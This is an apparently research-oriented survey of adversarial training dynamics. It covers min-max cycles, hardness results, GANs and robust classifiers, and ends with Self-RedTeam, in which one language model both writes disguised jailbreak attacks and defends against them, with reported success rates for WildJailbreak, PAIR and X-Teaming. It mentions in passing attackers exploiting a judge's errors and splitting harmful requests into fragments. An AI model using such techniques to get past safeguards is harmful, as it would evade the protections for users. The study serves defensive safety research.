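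In the sigmoid example, with u = tanh(x/2) and v = tanh(y/2), adding the penalty (λ/2)(u² − v²) to the payoff makes the sum cosh x + cosh y fall at the rate λ(u² + v²), which is zero only at the equilibrium. In general, when the original equilibrium is unique and satisfies a curvature condition, a small λ moves it only slightly. A larger λ moves it further but makes convergence exponentially faster.

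The same paper analyses a small generative adversarial network that learns the spread of a normal distribution. The payoff is (1 − a²)v − v²/2, where a is the generator's parameter, with a true value of 1, and v is the discriminator's parameter. The players converge to v = 0 and a = 1 or −1, and either value of a gives the right spread. Without the penalty term v²/2, they circle instead of converging. Simulations with sampled data, small learning rates and large batches gave the same results.

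A KL penalty resembles λ more closely than a penalty on the weights would, because it is strictly convex in the model's output distribution. The theorem still doesn't cover language models, since it assumes separate parameters for each output.

More recent work reduces some of these gaps. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) applies the hidden-game approach to neural networks and examines the roles of architecture, initialisation and training dynamics. It also describes an algorithm with convergence guarantees for finite step sizes. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) uses hidden convexity in games with several states, and notes that the same structure appears in policy optimisation, the family of methods that includes policy gradients.

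### A cycle that attracts

The cycles in bilinear games are fragile. Each starting point has its own orbit, and an extragradient step or a weak penalty is enough to make the players spiral inwards. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show that a small change to the payoff can produce a cycle that draws in nearby players and withstands these remedies. Their example, with a small constant c, is

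f(x, y) = xy + c(y²/2 − y⁴/4).

Both gradients vanish only at the origin. With small steps and equal speeds, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate c(y² − y⁴). On a circle of radius r, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, so the outward and inward pushes balance at r² = 4/3. The players drift towards this circle from both sides, so for small c the attracting cycle lies close to radius 1.15.

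The defender's safest choice is x = 0, where the best attacks, y = 1 and y = −1, each cause harm of c/4. As in the earlier cosine game, training can't settle there. For c = 0.1, the harm at x = 0 is at most 0.025. If training stops at the far end of the cycle, with x = 1.15 and y near 0, the log records almost no harm, but the best attack could cause harm of about 2.2.

A faster attacker narrows the cycle but does not remove it. For small c, the attacker swings between about −1.15 and 1.15 at any ratio τ, while the defender's swing shrinks roughly as 1/√τ. At τ = 4 and c = 0.1, the worst harm on the cycle is about 1.0.

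Extragradient fails here because its correction is too small. At each step, its inward pull changes the squared distance from the origin by an amount proportional to η², while the payoff's outward push near the origin changes it by an amount proportional to ηc. The push is stronger once η is smaller than c. The table gives the approximate radius of the cycle for c = 0.1 and equal speeds.

| Rule | η = 0.01 | η shrinking to zero |
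|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| Alternating GDA | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Extragradient | 1.10 | 1.15 |

When step sizes decay, the difference between the rules disappears. The extragradient correction shrinks faster than the ordinary gradient step, so in the long run every rule in the table follows the same continuous motion, which leads to the cycle. Hsieh and colleagues prove this for a broad family of methods that includes optimistic updates and schedules in which one player takes several steps for each step of the other. The result also holds for noisy gradients if the noise has zero mean and bounded variance. With small enough steps, a pair that starts near an attracting cycle converges to it with probability as close to 1 as desired.

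With fixed steps, extragradient with η above c instead reaches the origin in this game, and so did Adam in the paper's experiments. Hsieh and colleagues call the origin a very bad solution because the attacker is at its own worst point there. But x = 0 is the best available choice for a team that will release only the defender.

In a second example, a good equilibrium attracts players that start close to it, but an unstable cycle surrounds it. Players that start outside this cycle move towards a second, attracting cycle. With enough noise in the gradients, training is very unlikely to find the equilibrium.

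### Why no update rule works for every game

*On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) shows that no "reasonable" algorithm converges in every game. Reasonable here means that the algorithm stops only where every player's gradient is zero and almost never converges to a strict maximum, a point where each player can reduce its own loss by moving in any direction.

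Letcher constructs a two-player game whose only resting point is a strict maximum. The players' interaction is zero-sum, but each player's loss also includes a term that depends only on its own parameters, and both losses grow without limit far from the origin. An algorithm has four possible outcomes: both losses grow to infinity, the players converge to the strict maximum, they stop where some gradient is not zero, or they keep moving within a bounded region. In 1,000 runs with a learning rate of 0.01, extragradient, optimistic updates, LOLA and other methods all kept the players moving within a bounded region.

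A second game is fully zero-sum:

f(x, y) = xy − x²/2 + x⁴/4 + y²/2 − y⁴/4.

Under GDA with small steps and equal speeds, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴. This rate is positive at distances below 1, except at the origin, and negative at distances above √2. The players therefore end up in the ring between those distances, which contains no resting point. Letcher proves that the other methods also fail to converge here if their learning rates are small enough, even when those rates stay constant.

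Training may still fail to settle when a good equilibrium is added to the game. Letcher shows that the region from which players reach it can be so small that a random start almost always misses it. In ordinary training, the loss can serve as a general measure of progress, a continuous quantity that falls at every step until training stops, but no such quantity exists for reasonable algorithms that stay bounded in these games.

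Letcher's definition of "reasonable" excludes some rules that would produce the safest defender. In the zero-sum game above, the safest defender is again x = 0, with equally good attacks at y = 1 and y = −1. A rule that stopped at x = 0 and y = 1 would produce this defender, but it would count as unreasonable because the defender's gradient there is not zero. The rule of long turns that Jin and colleagues analyse aims at such points. The impossibility result doesn't contradict their guarantee, which concerns the worst-case harm φ(x).

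### How hard it is to find a resting point

A resting point can also exist but be impractical to find. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) study approximate local equilibria, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. Such a point always exists on a closed, bounded and convex set if the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance and δ is below √(2ε/L).

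Finding it is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no efficient general method is known. The standard example uses a network of one-way links in which each node has at most one link in and one link out. A path that starts at a node with no link in must end somewhere, but it may pass through exponentially many nodes first. Finding a Nash equilibrium in general finite games is in the same class.

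The paper also proves, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that an algorithm that can only query values and gradients of f may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Minimising a single loss takes only on the order of BL/ε queries, where B bounds the size of the loss. Each step of gradient descent lowers that loss, which limits how many steps it can take, whereas in a game one player can undo the other's progress.

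The 2020 proof is seriously limited because it makes each player's allowed positions depend on the other player's position. An attacker and a defender with separate weights face no such restriction. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) still relied on linked constraints, though it found that the problem is hard even for bilinear payoffs when the two players' constraints differ.

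Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding an approximate resting point is PPAD-hard even when each parameter can range freely between 0 and 1. Hardness proofs for other games often make one player imitate the other, but this is difficult in a zero-sum game because the player being imitated gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead build a payoff from two hard problems, so that any approximate resting point gives a solution to at least one of them. No algorithm can therefore find such a point in every game of this kind in polynomial time unless all PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time.

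*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) extends the unconditional result to separate constraints and concludes that no efficient method of the gradient-descent type exists for these games in general. These proofs use very complicated payoffs, so *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) examines whether hardness appears even with quadratic payoffs. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) studies games in two dimensions. CLS, which contains the problem of finding a resting point of ordinary gradient descent, is a smaller class than PPAD, so hardness for CLS is a weaker result.

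These are all worst-case results. They rule out a method that works quickly on every smooth payoff, but a method may still work quickly on the payoff for a particular attacker and defender. They also don't affect the guarantees for concave attackers. A team doesn't need training to reach a resting point if it can show by other means that its defender is safe enough.

### Noise, KL penalties and short runs

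Hsieh and colleagues' theorem covers noisy updates, so noise alone does not prevent these cycles in language-model training. The theorem requires the average update to approach the true gradient as the steps shrink. Clipping may meet this requirement, because a very small step rarely moves a text's probability past the clipping limit. Dividing rewards by a group's standard deviation does not, because it changes the average update at every step size, and Adam's rescaling has a similar effect. Training with these methods therefore follows different dynamics, which may or may not include cycles.

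A KL penalty can remove a cycle if it is strong enough. Adding (β/2)(x² − y²) to Hsieh and colleagues' example shrinks the cycle's squared radius, for small steps and equal speeds, to about

r² = (4/3)(1 − 2β/c).

The cycle disappears once β exceeds c/2, which is 0.05 for c = 0.1. For β between c/2 and c, the players settle at the origin even though the attacker is still at a local minimum of its penalised payoff. The penalty in this example is centred on the safest defender, but a reference model isn't always the safest one. Letcher's games also include terms that keep the players from moving too far, but those terms curve downwards near the origin. A KL penalty curves upwards at the reference model in every direction that changes the model's outputs, so the impossibility result doesn't imply that a strongly penalised loop must cycle.

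The number of training steps may matter more than any of this. In the example with c = 0.1, alternating updates with η = 0.01 take about 630 steps to complete a lap, and a pair that starts at a distance of 0.1 takes roughly 6,000 steps to reach a distance of 1. After 500 steps, the number of iterations in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the pair would be at a distance of about 0.13, without having finished a lap. Steps in this game and in a language-model loop are not comparable, but a run can end long before its eventual behaviour appears, so a flat training curve is weak evidence of convergence.

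Letcher's paper and the one by Hsieh and colleagues both leave open whether such cycles occur in large practical games. A team can look for them by testing each saved defender against attackers saved earlier in the run. If attacks that had stopped working succeed again, training may be cycling.

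## What image generators and robust classifiers settled at

Researchers trained image networks against each other for years before they tried it with language models, and several teams examined the point where training stopped. Most of this evidence dates from 2017 to 2023, and the networks were small by current standards. But it includes measurements of curvature at the end of training, which can show whether real networks stop at the same kinds of points as the small games.

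### Generators and discriminators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator. The original payoff is

V = average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(generated image)),

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real. The discriminator maximises V and the generator minimises it. The generator therefore has the defender's role, and it is also the network that the developer keeps. If it can reproduce the distribution of real images exactly, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which the discriminator gives every image a probability of one half.

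Later versions changed this payoff. In the non-saturating GAN, the generator maximises the average of log D(generated image). This gives it stronger gradients when the discriminator confidently rejects generated images, but the two models' goals are no longer exact opposites. In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator gives scores instead of probabilities, and V is the average score of real images minus that of generated ones. A limit on how steeply the score can change keeps V finite.

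In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) gave the two networks separate learning rates so that the discriminator could adapt to a slowly changing generator. Their convergence proof assumes that the discriminator converges for any fixed generator, and that the generator converges if the discriminator is always at its convergence point for the current generator. The proof also requires the generator's step size to shrink faster than the discriminator's, so that τ, the ratio of the discriminator's step size to the generator's, grows without limit.

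Heusel and colleagues call the resulting point a local Nash equilibrium, but their assumptions don't guarantee one. Game A satisfies them, but its only resting point is a local minimax point, not a Nash equilibrium. The later timescale theorems lead to the same conclusion.

In experiments on four image datasets, separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator produced better images than conventional training. Heusel and colleagues had to search for suitable rates. They warn that a generator with the higher learning rate may still disturb the discriminator very little.

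### Curvature at the end of training

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested whether GANs stop at local Nash equilibria. They trained non-saturating and Wasserstein GANs on numbers from a mixture of two normal distributions, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR10). In each case they took the best-performing parameters, checked that the gradients there were small, and estimated two sets of eigenvalues.

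The eigenvalues of the joint Jacobian show whether a point is stable, as in the small games, and whether the training dynamics rotate near it. The eigenvalues of each network's own matrix of second derivatives show whether that network is at a local optimum against a fixed opponent. Because the matrices are large, Berard and colleagues computed only the eigenvalues of largest magnitude.

Most of the points where training ended appeared stable, but the generator was always at a saddle point of its own loss, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The generator could have lowered its loss with the discriminator frozen, so none of these points was a local Nash equilibrium. The generators still scored well on standard measures of image quality.

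The evidence against Nash equilibria is stronger than the evidence for stability. A single clearly negative eigenvalue rules out a minimum, whereas stability depends on all the eigenvalues, including the small ones the method left out.

The end points could still have been good ones for a generator that moves first, as in game A, but Berard and colleagues did not measure the curvature S needed to check this. The end point of the non-saturating GAN trained on CIFAR10 was clearly not a good one in this sense, because the discriminator was also at a saddle point and so was not giving even a locally best reply. This looks like a spurious fixed point, although the images were good.

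Berard and colleagues also looked for rotation. They drew a straight line from the initial parameters to the final ones and measured the angle between this line and the players' joint gradient. If the players head directly for the end point, the gradient lies along the line and reverses as the line passes that point. If they circle it, the gradient is at right angles to the line except very close to the end point. The GANs trained on images showed a mixture of these patterns, as they would if they spiralled inward. So the rotation seen in the small games also occurs in networks that produce realistic images.

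A small example in the paper shows how the discriminator can hold the generator at a saddle point. The generator has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and the discriminator has one, φ. Their losses are

generator: (θ₂ − φθ₁ − 1)² − ½(θ₁ + φθ₂ − 1)²

discriminator: φ(5θ₁ + 4θ₂ − 9).

Both gradients vanish at θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 and φ = 0. If φ stays at 0, the generator can lower its loss by moving θ₁ in either direction. But moving θ₁ also changes φ, which turns the saddle, so the direction that lowered the loss soon raises it. The players spiral back to where they started. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball that stays on a saddle because the saddle is spinning.

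For the non-saturating GAN on MNIST, the discriminator's learning rate was a quarter of the generator's. For the Wasserstein GAN, the rates were equal, but the discriminator took five steps for each generator step. The generator ended at a saddle point in both cases. Some runs with the Adam optimiser ended at unstable points, but their images were about as good.

### When the best generator is not at a Nash equilibrium

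Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, tested whether trained GANs had reached a Nash equilibrium, where changing the generator alone cannot lower its loss. They trained three kinds of GAN on MNIST and on photographs of faces, for 200,000 generator steps each, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six runs the generator's loss fell rapidly, and the images lost all their quality.

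Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that some GANs have no equilibrium, so training may have had none to reach. Suppose the real data are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator outputs wz + u, where z is standard normal noise and w is at most 1 in size, so it can't match the spread of the data. In a Wasserstein GAN, the generator comes closest with w = 1 and u = 0. The real numbers are then further from zero on average than the generated ones, so the best discriminator scores each number by its distance from zero, and the payoff is 0.80.

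If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator can now improve its loss by moving all its output away from zero. At u = 3 the payoff is −1.40, but the true distance between the two distributions grows from 0.80 to 3.00. As in the experiment, the loss improves while the output gets worse. The theorem covers several types of GAN, but only when the generator cannot spread its output as widely as the data. When the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce, Wasserstein GANs of this kind do have a Nash equilibrium.

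Farnia and Ozdaglar therefore propose a different target, the proximal equilibrium. The discriminator may improve its reply before the payoff is evaluated, but it incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the distance it moves. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes the two extremes of this concept: an extremely large penalty gives a Nash equilibrium, and zero penalty gives a Stackelberg equilibrium with the generator as leader. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) treats GANs as Stackelberg games from the start.

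Other work made GAN training more stable by changing the payoff. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) shows that GANs without a regulariser can fail to converge even when training starts near the equilibrium, and that suitable penalties on the discriminator's gradient make it converge from there. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) combine such a penalty with a loss that compares real and generated images directly. They prove local convergence and drop the tricks that earlier GANs relied on. Their simpler model outperforms StyleGAN2, a leading older GAN, on several image datasets.

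A GAN developer can ignore a missing Nash equilibrium if the images look right, but a safety team can't judge a defender by its current outputs alone, because its quality depends on how it handles attacks that nobody has tried yet. Farnia and Ozdaglar's test doesn't measure this either, since it freezes the follower and trains the leader. That is the reverse of the earlier check, which froze the defender.

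### A fresh attack at every step

Work on robust classifiers is closer to red-teaming. An attacker makes small changes to an image's pixels, and the classifier should still give the right label. Let x be the classifier's weights, a an image, c its label and δ the changes, each no larger than ε. The goal is

min over x of the average over all (a, c) of [max over δ of L(x; a + δ, c)],

where L is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The defender leads and the attacker follows.

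*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* made this nested form of training standard. Its attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within ε of the original image. It repeatedly moves each pixel a small distance in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any change that exceeds ε. The classifier then takes one training step on the altered images, and the next attack starts over. On CIFAR10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, the attack used seven steps of size 2 and an ε of 8.

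This is close to the rule of long turns, whose guarantee requires a nearly optimal attacker. The paper tested how close PGD comes to optimal by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset. The restarts found many different local maxima with almost the same loss. This suggests that PGD finds about the best attack available to a gradient method, though a rare and much stronger attack could still exist.

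During training, the loss on attacked images fell steadily, with no sign of cycling. The finished CIFAR10 classifier labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step attack. The MNIST classifier was 89.3 per cent accurate under the strongest attack tested. Small networks trained this way sometimes gave every image the same label.

### How a weak attacker ruins the defender

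A seven-step attack makes each training step several times as expensive, so researchers tried a single large step, known as the fast gradient sign method. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that this could work as well as some multi-step training or fail completely, depending on small details. Their results on CIFAR10, again with a limit of 8, include these:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under a 50-step attack |
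|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| One step of 10 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16 from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven smaller steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues call the failure catastrophic overfitting. The classifier becomes more robust for a while, then loses almost all its robustness within a few passes through the data. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives an example in which this happened around the 13th pass. Accuracy against the one-step attack used in training rose sharply at the same time, so a team that measured only that accuracy would have seen an improvement.

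A one-step attack computes the slope of the loss at its starting point and treats that slope as constant across the allowed range. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) explains that the loss suddenly becomes much less linear when the collapse occurs, so a single step no longer produces a strong attack. The training loss f(x, y) is then low because the attack is weak, while the worst-case loss φ(x) is high.

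The table fits this explanation. A step of 16 always moves each pixel to the edge of its allowed range, so the classifier never trains on smaller changes. A step of 10 from a random starting point often stops inside the range, which makes the attacks more varied.

Researchers still disagree about what causes catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that a network has learned to recognise, while *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drifting weights. *SORA* (2026) lists random noise and step sizes that adapt during training among the remedies. It also notes that the collapse is more common with one-step attacks but can happen with other attacks too.

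### When the defender overreacts to a perfect attack

Training can also fail when the attack is as strong as possible. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker and the defender take turns, each giving its exact best reply to the other's last move.

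Take a single feature that averages 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other. The attacker can shift it by up to 0.02, which is enough to swap the two averages. Let x be the weight that the classifier gives this feature and y the distance by which the attacker moves each class towards the other. With a small penalty on large weights, and ignoring the spread of the data, the loss is

f(x, y) = 1 − x(0.01 − y) + 0.005x².

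The next steps are the same in the paper and the example. If x is positive, the attacker's best reply is y = 0.02. The feature now points to the wrong class, so the defender's best reply is x = −1. The attacker switches to y = −0.02, the defender replies with x = 3, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. At the Nash equilibrium, x = 0 and y = 0.01. The attacker uses only half its budget, which makes the feature useless, so the classifier ignores it.

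Balcan and colleagues tested 2,000 weak features of this kind and one robust feature, which matched the label 70 per cent of the time and which the attacker could not reverse. Alternating best replies produced a classifier that was right on every unaltered input but had zero robust accuracy. They then substituted the formula for the best attack into the loss and minimised the result directly. This classifier relied on the robust feature and scored 70 per cent with and without an attack.

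In the one-feature example, the substituted loss is

φ(x) = 1 − 0.01x + 0.02|x| + 0.005x²,

which has its minimum at x = 0. At any other point its slope is the same as the gradient the defender sees just after an attack. The two methods therefore differ only in how far the defender moves before the attacker replies. If the defender takes one small step at a time, x approaches zero and stays near it.

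Balcan and colleagues confirmed this on real images by training linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. When the defender took one gradient step per attack, both methods gave similar robust accuracy. With two steps per attack, robust accuracy under the alternating method fell by about 10 percentage points, and with three steps it fell by almost 20. Training a defender for longer against each attack can therefore make it less robust.

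The non-convergence theorem requires many weak features and a strong enough penalty on the weights. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) argues that such theories cover only toy models, but finds a similar mechanism in deep networks. It attributes robust overfitting, a gradual loss of robustness late in training, to classifiers memorising non-robust features after the learning rate drops.

### Randomised defenders

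In the linear model, the attacker loses nothing by altering a feature that the classifier ignores. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) penalize the attacker slightly for each change and prove that the game then has no pure Nash equilibrium. The attacker now alters only the inputs that it can push across the boundary between two classes. This empties a strip on one side of the boundary, so the defender does best by assigning that strip to the other class. The old attack then fails, and the attacker needs a new one.

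Pinot and colleagues also prove that a random choice between two classifiers can have a lower worst-case loss than a standard or robust classifier alone. The second classifier is the best reply to the optimal attack on the first, so an attack that fools one tends to fail on the other. In their CIFAR10 experiment, the mixture used an adversarially trained classifier 80 per cent of the time and a second classifier otherwise. It scored 55 per cent under attack, compared with 42 per cent for the adversarially trained classifier alone.

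Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the usual PGD attacks are poorly suited to random mixtures and that the measured gain does not hold up against a better attack. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that a second team independently broke the defence, and derives the conditions under which such mixtures do help.

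The theoretical case for randomising still holds. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist when the attacker and defender may both randomise. But the theorem is about the best possible attack, so it can't justify a score measured with a weaker one.

### Giving the attacker a different goal

Robey, Latorre and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) that nested training usually gives the attacker the wrong goal. The attacker should cause errors, but it maximises cross-entropy, which is only an upper bound on the error.

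Suppose a classifier has ten classes. One change to an image gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, another class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The classifier is still right, with a cross-entropy of 2.2. A different change gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, which makes the classifier wrong but gives a cross-entropy of only 0.71. Maximising cross-entropy therefore selects the first change, even though only the second causes a misclassification.

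Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the margin, the amount by which a wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's score. A positive margin always means an error. The attacker runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

The comparison of the two approaches used CIFAR10, with ten attack steps in both training and testing. The table gives accuracy under attack for the best version saved during training and for the last one.

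| Attacker's goal in training | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 46.7% | 39.9% |
| Margin | 45.7% | 45.4% |

The margin attacker did not raise the peak, but it largely prevented the later decline. It needs about nine times as many gradient computations per attack step, because CIFAR10 has nine wrong classes for each image. The improvement comes from the better attacker, because the defender's update still leaves out the response term, which would account for how the attacker changes in response to the defender.

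### When the attacker is a language model

The attacks on classifiers have no weights. Each one is computed from scratch against the current classifier, so it can't fall behind. A language-model attacker learns gradually and keeps behavior it learned against earlier defenders. It can lag behind the current defender or lose the ability to produce attacks that once worked, so learning speeds and turn lengths matter much more.

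Searching for a better attack is also harder with text than with images. Pixel changes are continuous and stay within a small range, so researchers can follow gradients and restart the search thousands of times. Text is discrete and the range of possible prompts is enormous, so restarting the search around a single prompt can't confirm that no better attack exists elsewhere. An attacker that learns from a judge's scores may find one successful style and keep repeating it.

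Success is also harder to define for LLMs, because a judge has to decide whether a reply is harmful, whereas an image has a correct label. An attacker can exploit the judge's mistakes, just as an image attacker can raise cross-entropy without causing a misclassification. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that adversarial problems for LLMs are less clearly defined than the older ones, and harder to solve and evaluate.

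Writing and judging text takes a lot of compute, so teams have a reason to use less of it on the attacker, as researchers did when they chose one-step attacks. If the attack success rate is low because the attacker is predictable, further training against that attacker does little to improve the defender.

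## Self-RedTeam: one model playing both sides

Self-RedTeam trains a single language model both to write attacks and to withstand them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) justifies the method with a theorem that if the game between attacker and defender reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. In experiments the method made models considerably safer, but enough attacks still succeeded to show that training had not reached that equilibrium.

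### One round of the game

Each round starts from a seed, a plain request that is either harmful or benign. The model first gets the attacker's instructions and rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become a disguised request with the same aim, and a benign seed should become a prompt that looks suspicious but is innocent. The same model then gets the defender's instructions and replies. In both roles it reasons privately before answering, and neither role sees the other's reasoning. Half the seeds go to the defender without rewriting, so the defender trains on equal shares of plain harmful, rewritten harmful, plain benign and rewritten benign prompts.

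The 7-billion-parameter classifier WildGuard judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless reply and loses it for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses that amount for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a benign one. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. If both amounts are 1, the defender's totals are as follows:

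| Judge's label for the prompt | Defender's reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | 2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful answer | 0 |

Training also uses two smaller rewards that are not part of the zero-sum game. Both roles earn one for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer, and the attacker earns the other if the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed.

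The last two rows show a weakness. If an attack is disguised so well that the judge labels it benign, the defender gets no more reward for refusing than for giving a harmful answer. The attacker has little reason to look for such disguises during training, because it gets more reward for attacks that the judge still recognises as harmful, but attackers after release don't have that incentive.

The loop turns the rewards into policy-gradient updates, adds a weak KL penalty towards the initial model, and applies both roles' updates to the same weights. Before each update, it normalises each role's training signal separately, subtracting that role's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the defender wins most rounds, most of its rewards are positive and most of the attacker's are negative, so a shared average would reinforce nearly every reply and discourage nearly every attack. With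 separate averages, the loop compares attacks with other attacks and replies with other replies. Liu and colleagues found separate normalisation critical for learning both roles in one model.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight, as in other loops. If a successful attack earns 1, a failed one earns −1 and attacks succeed with probability p, the normalised reward for a success is √((1 − p)/p). This reward is 1 when half the attacks succeed and about 10 when 1 per cent do.

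The two roles share one set of weights and one learning rate, so a team can't raise the attacker's learning rate separately. The earlier results on the timescale ratio τ support using a fast attacker when the defender moves first, but here the team could only approximate this by giving the attacker's updates more weight.

Liu and colleagues chose a single model mainly to save memory. Self-play took 44 to 48 per cent longer than training only the defender on fixed prompts, but needed no extra GPU memory. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes another loop that trains one shared set of weights on both the attack and defence rewards.

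### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns a simpler game without seeds. Let r(a, b) be the judge's score for reply b to prompt a. The score is −1 if the reply is unsafe and at least 0 if it is safe. The defender maximises the score and the attacker minimises it. The theorem also assumes that a refusal always scores 0.

Let V be the defender's average score at a Nash equilibrium. The defender could refuse everything and score 0 against any attacker, so V is at least 0. If the defender's average score on some prompt were below V, the attacker would gain by sending that prompt every time. The defender's average score is therefore at least V, and so at least 0, on every prompt.

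Liu and colleagues state in their appendix that the proof does not establish whether training reaches an equilibrium. In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk about the method, Jaques (2025) likewise says that the defender is fully safe if the game converges. *DACE* (2026) starts from a similar guarantee but argues that real training drifts into local optima, where the attacker repeats a few attacks and the defender forgets earlier ones.

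The argument extends to training that stops near an equilibrium. If the attacker could still gain ε₁ by changing only its own strategy, and the defender could likewise gain ε₂, the same two steps show that the average score on any prompt is at least −(ε₁ + ε₂). To use this bound, a team would need to know how much the best possible attacker could gain, which is what it hoped to learn from the theorem.

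The theorem also bounds an average score, although Liu and colleagues state it as if each prompt had a single reply. A language model samples its replies, so the same prompt can get a safe reply one time and an unsafe one the next. If no safe reply scores above 0, an average of 0 requires every reply to be safe. But if a helpful safe reply scores 0.5 and a harmful reply scores −1, a defender that gives the safe reply two-thirds of the time and the harmful one a third of the time also averages 0.

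At an equilibrium, the defender can give unsafe replies only to prompts the attacker never sends. On the prompts the attacker does send, the defender must give only its highest-scoring replies, all of which are safe because a refusal is always available. The subgame-perfect equilibrium that Wen and colleagues aim for would also rule out unsafe replies to unsent prompts, since it requires the best reply to every prompt.

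The proof also assumes that the attacker could choose any prompt and send it every time, and that the defender could switch to refusing everything without changing the attacker. In Self-RedTeam, however, the attacker must work from seeds, and any change to the shared weights can affect both roles. Liu and colleagues treat the formatting and labelling rewards as soft limits on what each player may do. On that reading, the equilibrium defender is safe only against attackers that stay within those limits.

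The game also ends after one prompt and one reply, so the theorem doesn't cover attacks spread over a conversation. In *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, including Liu and Jaques, study attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. They prove that a defender that sees only a fixed number of recent prompts cannot, in general, block all such attacks and still help with harmless requests.

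### Measured safety

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, as well as Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it with its safety training removed. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after Self-RedTeam. WildJailbreak is a fixed set of attacks built from tactics that real users have tried. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly after seeing the target's replies. X-Teaming plans attacks over several turns.

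| Model | WildJailbreak | PAIR | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 76 → 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | not reported | not reported |

The method clearly helps, but more than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks still succeed against the 14B model. The success rate of X-Teaming, an attack from outside the training game, fell only from 76 to 66 per cent against the same model. That test used 50 harmful requests, so the fall is five requests and could be due to chance. The fall for the 3B model, from 88 to 62 per cent, is too large to dismiss as chance.

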